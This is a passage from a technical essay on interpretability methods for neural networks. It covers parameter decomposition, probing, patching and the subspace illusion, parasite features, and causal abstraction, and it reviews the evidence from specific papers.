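The new method was less sensitive to its settings and recovered the known mechanisms in toy networks more accurately. It also avoided shrinking the learned parts, a problem similar to the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes in an SAE. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended the method to transformers. They recovered the expected two-step circuit from a toy model of induction, in which a network continues a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the first time. In GPT-2 small, they found parts for concepts such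 as golf and basketball.

### Why unneeded parts must be harmless

The method uses random multipliers because the rotation example shows that a simpler test, switching off all the unneeded parts and checking the output, isn't enough.

One possible decomposition has three parts, each of which reads one of the arrows A, B and C and writes the rotated version of it. If the input is A, then A's part produces the correct output alone, so the decomposition passes a test that switches the other two parts off. But A has a dot product of −0.5 with both B and C, so when their parts are on, each subtracts half of its own rotated arrow from the output. The total is then 1.5 times the correct answer, so the decomposition fails a test that leaves the supposedly unneeded parts on. Parts for two directions at right angles pass this test, and they match how the layer works.

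The same rule excludes combined features when the network handles colour and shape separately. A part for "red circle" responds to the redness of a red square, so it makes the output worse when it's active. The rule also makes memorising individual inputs difficult, because a part that produces the right answer for one input must not make the output worse for any other.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving their decomposition between half and four times the usual number of available parts. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts every time. The number of features that transcoders used, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. In a direct comparison, 57% of the features in a small set of transcoders had more than one match in a larger set, which suggests that they had split. In a similar comparison for parameter decomposition, 2.7% of the parts had more than one match.

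The |x| network is a simpler case. The altered version that recovers x has the same activations but different second-layer weights. The parts of a decomposition must add up to the network's weights, so the two networks cannot have the same decomposition.

Parameter decomposition might still report one part for each neuron in both networks, since only one neuron is active at a time. Both parts add to the output in the first network, while one adds and the other subtracts in the second, so the parts' effects on the output show whether the network keeps the sign. A transcoder also reveals this, so the example is a reason to look beyond activations but not to prefer weights over transcoders. The rotation is a better reason to prefer weights.

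### Decomposing a whole language model

Choosing multipliers at random rarely produces the worst combination of parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful combinations in a language model decomposed with random multipliers, they found some that made the output worse than random guessing, although they had changed only supposedly unimportant parts. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), includes such a search in training. It repeatedly adjusts the multipliers of unneeded parts to do as much damage as possible, while training the decomposition to withstand these changes. It also penalizes parts that are needed very often, to encourage parts with only one job.

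They applied VPD to the 67-million-parameter model, splitting all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers. About 10,000 parts ended up in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token position. Many attention parts spanned several attention heads, the separate units into which an attention layer is normally divided. For example, one pair of parts accounted for attention to recent tokens across several heads.

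The decomposition noticeably worsens the model's performance. With all its parts on, the loss rises only from 2.71 to 2.72, but with only the needed parts on, it rises to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. When VPD replaced only the MLP layers, the loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 in both of the conditions that had caused problems for the transcoders. The best transcoders did better in the condition they were trained for, so VPD is more consistent across conditions but not more accurate.

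A longer search for harmful combinations can still make the decomposition fail. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320 steps. So by the method's own definition, some parts marked as unneeded matter in some combinations.

However, Bushnaq and colleagues don't want the decomposition to resist such a search completely. Interference from inactive features mostly cancels on typical inputs, but a search can make it add up by switching off only the parts that push an output down. They therefore evaluate the decomposition with multipliers that stay the same across a batch of texts, so the search has to find faults that affect many inputs. They have no firm answer to how much resistance is enough.

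The parts also depend on the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part in one run with the most similar part in another, and the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for both the directions read and the directions written. Transcoders trained to predict a single layer scored about 0.8. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition, and they consider faithfulness more important than agreement between runs. That may be right, but parameter decomposition hasn't yet produced a unique list of a network's mechanisms, and may never.

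### Compute and tuning

VPD's rank-one parts take little memory to store, but the helper network that estimates their importance is large. It has eight layers, each much wider than the target model's four, and it takes in the activations from all 24 matrices at once, at every position in the text. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as in the matrices it helps to decompose. Training the decomposition took about 13 billion token positions, while the transcoders in the comparison took 500 million.

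The helper network is large enough to renew the original worry about strong extractors. It can look ahead in the text and combine information from different layers in ways the target model can't. In principle, it could compute the answer itself and then select parts that produce it. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a decomposition could easily "cheat" like this if training switched off everything except the selected parts. The harmful combinations are meant to prevent this, because they may leave unselected parts on, which would spoil the answer. How well a decomposition withstands the search for such combinations is therefore also the best evidence that its helper network's selections reflect the target model's computation.

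The method also needs careful tuning. If the penalty on importance is too high, the decomposition collapses, and if it's too low, too many parts are needed at once. That penalty and two learning rates usually take the most work. LessWrong

 hosted the announcement of VPD, which LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) also published as a recording. In it, the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

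### Dependence on the data

The weights are the same for every text, but which parts are needed depends on the text. Suppose a layer reads colour and shape separately, and the decomposition's training text mentions only red squares, with both properties always equally strong. A single part that reads "red plus square" and writes both results can then produce the layer's entire output. The remaining weights respond only to the difference between red and square, which is always zero on this text, so switching them on or off has no effect. The decomposition therefore passes every test even though it merges colour and shape, which the network keeps separate.

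Training on more varied text would fix this example. The problem is harder to fix when the network uses two mechanisms all the time. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter says the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if they were all active on every token. The method relies on sparse use to choose among the many possible ways of splitting a matrix, so it has no basis for separating mechanisms that are always in use.

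### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, dropped some of VPD's requirements so that they could decompose larger models. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), also uses rank-one parts, but a sparse encoder like an SAE's switches each part on or off. The encoder's output must also reconstruct the network's activations, and the active parts must reproduce the output of the matrix they come from. Training therefore doesn't need to send a signal through all the later layers.

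They decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, into 442,368 parts. They decomposed only one matrix each from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. To measure a part's interpretability, they showed a language model five examples and asked it to pick the one that didn't belong to that part. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
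|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder, treated as a parameter decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

VPD scores close to chance on the two larger models, which casts doubt on the claim that it's ready for large models. But VPD needs a lot of tuning, and its developers didn't run this comparison. Adding ASPD's local training signal to VPD raised its score on Qwen-3-8B only slightly, to 24%.

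ASPD scores better but also guarantees less. Cao and colleagues left out both the requirement that the parts add up to the weights and the tests with unneeded parts switched on, because these had mixed or negative effects on their measures. Without them, nothing rules out the three false parts in the rotation example. The encoder can switch on A's part whenever the input is A, and the matrix's output is then exactly right. Like a transcoder, ASPD has to reproduce all of that output, whether or not a later layer uses it.

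## Testing whether the network uses a feature

None of these methods guarantees that the network uses every reported feature. An alternative is to leave the extractor unrestricted and then test each feature by changing it and seeing how the network's output changes. If such tests were reliable, the extractor's power wouldn't matter, because the tests would eliminate any feature the network doesn't use.

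### Earlier lessons from probing

Researchers had a similar debate about probes before SAEs became popular. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in some form, but a large enough probe may have learned to do the task on its own.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A network has no reason to represent random labels, so accuracy on this control task measures how much the probe can memorise. They called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. On ELMo, an early language model, probes with a hidden layer were hardly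 better than linear ones at predicting parts of speech, but much better at memorising random labels. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second but substantially less selective, so accuracy alone is not enough to conclude that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

Even a selective probe can find information that the network does not use. Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy showed this in 2021 with networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They arranged the data so that properties such as verb tense did not help with the task. Probes could still detect these properties in the trained networks, largely because the networks' initial word embeddings already contained them.

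In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues used amnesic probing to test directly whether a network uses a property. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the direction it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. Then they ran the rest of the network and compared how much its predictions worsened with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. In the language model BERT, how well a probe could read a property was a poor predictor of how much removing it worsened the predictions.

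Amnesic probing has limits too, because it removes anything else stored along the same directions as the target property, and a later layer might still recover that property nonlinearly.

### Information for a limited reader

Shannon's standard measure of information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. By that measure, a network's activations can never contain more information about a text's meaning than the text itself does, so the measure can't express what the layers achieve. In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues defined a measure, V-information, that depends on what the reader can compute:

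I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log f[x](y)]

Here X is the activation, Y is the property, and V is the set of predictors available to the reader. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average prediction loss that any predictor in V can reach given X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest without X. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

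Suppose an activation contains two features, each independently on or off with probability one half, and Y is 1 if exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. Guessing Y has a loss of 1 bit. A linear classifier can't do better, so for it the activation contains 0 bits about Y. A classifier with a hidden layer can compute Y, so for it the activation contains 1 bit.

V-information makes the idea of an accessible feature more precise, because we can let V be whatever a chosen part of the network could compute. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues took much the same approach in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), arguing that a probe meant to measure what a component could extract from its input should have exactly that component's structure. With a probe built like an attention head, they could mostly recover the grammatical structure of sentences from BERT and two similar models. They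 left open whether the models use this information, and V-information can't answer that either, because it measures what a reader could get out of an activation.

### Removing, adding and swapping features

To test use, researchers intervene on the activation in three main ways. Ablation subtracts a feature's contribution, f_i d_i, from it. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction. Patching gives the feature the value it has on another input. To patch from input A into input B along a direction v of length 1, one replaces B's activation with

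x_B + (x_A · v − x_B · v) v

and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

Any of these interventions can change the output even when the network doesn't use the feature as described. They may produce activations that the network never normally would. In the |x| network, removing the "positive number" feature changes the output even though the network ignores the sign. A lack of effect isn't conclusive either, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

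Patching has a further problem, which is that it can create a connection between a feature and the output that the network doesn't have.

### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens. Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers, (u, w). Inputs of type A always give (1, 0), and inputs of type B always give (−1, 0). Later layers use only w.

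The direction of u is causally disconnected, because it distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output. The direction of w is dormant, because changing the activation along it would change the output, but that activation is 0 on every real input. Any information the network uses about the input's type must therefore bypass this layer. The table shows what happens when we patch from A into B.

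| What we patch | Resulting activation | Value that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| u | (1, 0) | 0 |
| w | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The mixed direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Along the mixed direction, A and B differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to B's activation. This turns the difference in u into a change in w. Patching from B into A gives (0, −1), so later layers read −1. Someone who tested only the mixed direction would conclude that later layers use it to identify the type of input.

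Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. Given a text such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads pass later ones a signal that identifies the name to ignore, partly by its position. Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching has the intended effect. They searched the neurons of one MLP layer and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the other name on average.

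| Patch | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The residual stream direction passed both checks. The search could still find an effective direction after Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers.

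They got similar results for factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of that direction, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. They also proved that each such patch is equivalent to a small edit to the layer's weights. This may explain why researchers had earlier been able to edit a fact by changing a layer that didn't seem to store it.

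Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion to be common. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on what it writes. When one component sends a signal to a later one through the residual stream, the MLP layers in between also receive it, and some of it usually ends up in the dimensions that have no effect. The neurons can also write almost any direction to the residual stream. Both conditions for the illusion are therefore met even if the MLP layer plays no part in the task. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream, where information can't bypass the patch, and not relying on the final output alone.

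### What counts as an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the network can use a direction even if it overlaps with what later layers ignore.

Their example, taken from the original paper, is a network that receives a number x, computes the three hidden values (x, 0, x), and adds twice the second value to the third, so its output is x. Both sides agree that the third value carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) is a faithful direction. But the output depends on the combination (0, 2, 1), and part of (0, 0, 1) is at right angles to that, so this part doesn't affect the output. If we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along (0, 0, 1), the output becomes 5, which is correct. If we first remove the disconnected part of the direction, the output is only 1.8. The faithful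 direction therefore looks illusory by the test that Makelov and colleagues applied to GPT-2.

The figure of 1.8 depends on whether the direction is rescaled after part of it is removed. Removal shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues leave it at the reduced length. They say the original code rescales it to length 1. With rescaling, the output is exactly 5, so the faithful direction passes, although they say in a footnote that the shortfall would be even larger. The supposedly illusory direction in the same network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without. So the test either passes both directions or gives the illusory one the better score. Wu and colleagues are right that it can't identify the faithful direction here, but for a somewhat different reason.

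They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching along the MLP direction made the model switch names in only 4.2% of cases, which they would interpret as a failure to find anything. In their own work on another language model, patches gave the expected answer about 85% of the time. This criticism applies less to the results on factual recall, because those patches did change the model's answers.

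Patching the whole activation seems the more convincing test. In Wu and colleagues' network it gives 5, but in GPT-2's MLP layer it had no effect in the intended direction. If that layer were passing on the position of the names, replacing its whole activation would probably have had some effect. However, this only tests whether the layer as a whole matters, so it can't show whether a particular direction in it does.

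The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of the original paper, and that version says subspace patching can work if researchers check the results in other ways.

### Reading a feature and changing it

An intervention test also needs the right direction, and the best direction for reading a feature may be a bad one for changing it. Take the earlier example of a probe that reads "cat" without interference because it is at right angles to "happy". If "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1)/√2, this probe points along (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to the activation raises "cat" by 2 and lowers "happy" by about 1.4, because

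(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2

To change only "cat", we have to add a multiple of (1, 0). If we steered with the probe's direction instead, an effect of "happy" on the output would look like an effect of "cat". SAEs avoid this mistake in principle, because we read a feature with its encoder weights and change it with its decoder direction. But because the two are separate, an extractor could pair a direction that reads one thing with a direction that changes something else.

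In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that linear methods can make such pairs. They used distributed alignment search to look in a small language model for a feature that makes verbs plural when the subject is a woman, as in "The woman next to the counter are". English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow one. But one direction in the model separates male from female subjects, and another makes plural verbs more likely. The search combined them into one feature, and patching that feature changed whether the verb was singular or plural.

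This resembles the subspace illusion, but the network may use both directions for other purposes, so neither has to be disconnected or dormant. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if

- one direction separates the inputs into two groups,
- moving along another direction switches the output, and
- each group is tightly clustered along the first direction compared with how far the activations lie from the point where the output switches.

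The map can stretch as well as rotate, so it can turn a small difference along the first direction into a large move along the second. They prove a similar result for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

A more worrying case involves a feature researchers expected to find. To add 27 and 64, a model might compute a variable that records whether to carry a one. Sutter and colleagues found an apparent carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. When they replaced the variable's value with its value from a sum without a carry, the model answered 81 instead of 91.

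They then moved activations to many points in the plane the search had found and recorded the answers. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but moving activations along the other diagonal changed the answer by ten. In an ordinary case of verb agreement, by contrast, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their correct outputs. Removing the plane lowered Llama's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. The drop is about two and a half times the standard deviation of the random trials, so the plane may have some effect. But unless other components compensated for its removal, the model can add without it.

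Sutter and colleagues speculate that an SAE could likewise combine unrelated reading and changing directions in one feature. They didn't test this.

### Checking SAE features against the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look at both sides of a feature. They compare its encoder weights and decoder direction with the language model's own weights to predict what the feature does, and then ablate some features to test the predictions. The comparisons cover four roles:

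- **Recognising input tokens:** multiplying the encoder weights by the token embeddings shows which tokens should activate the feature.
- **Predicting output tokens:** multiplying the decoder direction by the model's output weights shows which next tokens the feature makes more likely.
- **Directing attention:** multiplying the decoder direction by the query weights of the next layer's attention heads shows how the feature changes what a position looks for.
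- **Attracting attention:** multiplying it by the key weights shows how the feature changes which later positions attend to this one.

They applied this to SAEs for three models. They counted a feature as semantic if its top predicted tokens were similar in spelling and in embedding, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On the output side, an average of 24.0% of features qualified in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

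These percentages are a poor guide to how many features the models use, because they are only predictions from the weights and depend on partly arbitrary cut-offs. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. About 50% of the Gemma features qualified when they used the 25th percentile instead, and about 10% when they used the 75th. The choice of cut-off had less effect on how the share varied with depth. In Llama, features that recognise tokens were common in early layers and features that predict tokens in late ones.

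For the ablations, they took up to 100 semantic features from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama. They removed each one where it was most active and measured the change in the score of its top predicted token. They compared this with the change from removing a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length.

The median change ranged across layers from 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Features selected for their role in attention also nearly always changed attention more than their comparison features did.

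The ablations show that the weights can predict some of a feature's effects. But Liu and Deng matched the semantic feature and the comparison feature only on the length of their decoder directions, not on their strength. They chose texts where the semantic feature was strongest and took the comparison feature at whatever strength it had there. Part of the gap between the two features' effects may therefore come from removing a larger vector for the semantic feature. There was also no reason to expect the comparison feature to affect the token being measured.

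Liu and Deng don't report what share of all features had a role that ablation confirmed. They tested samples from two of the three models. They also point out that ablation can't confirm what a feature reads, because it removes only what the feature writes. A feature could also matter in ways the four comparisons miss, for example by activating a neuron in a later MLP layer. So the study shows that many SAE features have real effects, but it doesn't show how many SAE features are statistical artefacts.

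### When the map is unrestricted

The tests so far use directions, but a network may also represent some things nonlinearly. Causal abstraction, the theory behind distributed alignment search, allows for this. Researchers propose an algorithm that the network might follow, with intermediate variables such as "carry the one". An alignment map then converts each activation into new coordinates, some of which stand for those variables. To test the algorithm, researchers swap a variable's coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back into an activation, and run the rest of the network. The algorithm passes if the network's output always matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

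Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves the task passes this test. The theorem has five conditions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
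4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild for a language model, and they make the test easy to pass because the map can work like a lookup table. Suppose one coordinate holds the algorithm's variable and the others identify the input. Swapping the variable between two inputs creates a combination that no real input produces. The map can translate this combination into any activation that gives the required output, and such an activation exists under the third condition. The map can do this for every swap even if the network never computed the variable.

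In practice, researchers have to learn the map from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues tested this on a task that involves choosing between two names, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. With a sufficiently complex map, the algorithm passed almost every test, even in models with random weights that couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, since they fail the fifth condition, so the experiment shows that the problem extends beyond the theorem. The largest model learned the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the algorithm fitted the model almost perfectly throughout training.

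Linear maps, by contrast, fitted the model better as it learned the task, and came close to a perfect fit only once it was fully trained. This suggests that the linear maps found something about the model, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that intuition. They call the choice between linear maps and more flexible ones a dilemma, because a linear map may miss nonlinear features, but a map that can represent any feature can also make almost any explanation fit. *Parasite Features* adds that even linear maps can find a variable that the network doesn't compute.

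*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an older argument in philosophy. If we can freely choose how physical states correspond to a program's states, almost any physical system can count as running almost any program. Philosophers had hoped to avoid this by also requiring the physical states to have the right causes and effects, but the theorem shows that this isn't enough if any correspondence is allowed.

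Testing on new inputs helps to some extent. Sutter and colleagues' complex map mostly failed on names that hadn't appeared in its training data, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names. Aryaman Arora and colleagues have also applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal tests, to measure how much of a method's success comes from the method itself.

### Why the extractor's power still matters

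SAEs are less vulnerable to this problem because ablating a feature always subtracts a multiple of a fixed direction. But the encoder determines when the feature is present and how much to subtract, so a powerful encoder could still make a feature pass the test.

Suppose the text is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the activation at an early layer represents the tower but not yet the city. A powerful encoder could recognise the tower, work out the city itself, and activate a feature for "Paris". If the feature's decoder direction makes later layers more likely to output "Paris", subtracting it will make "Paris" less likely, so the feature will pass the ablation test even though that layer didn't represent the city. Training the SAE to reconstruct the activation discourages this, because a direction that isn't in the activation doesn't help rebuild it. End-to-end training on the output alone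 gives less protection, because the false feature helps produce the right answer.

Limiting the encoder to what all the later layers together could compute wouldn't exclude this feature, because those layers compute the city. To exclude it, the encoder would have to be weaker, perhaps no stronger than the next layer.

A stricter ablation would remove only the activation's component along the "Paris" direction, regardless of the strength the encoder reports. In this example that component is zero, so the feature would fail the test. But when features overlap, the component along any direction also includes interference from other features, and removing all of it changes those features too. Removing only the part that belongs to "Paris" requires an encoder to separate it from the interference, so the result again depends on how powerful an encoder one allows.
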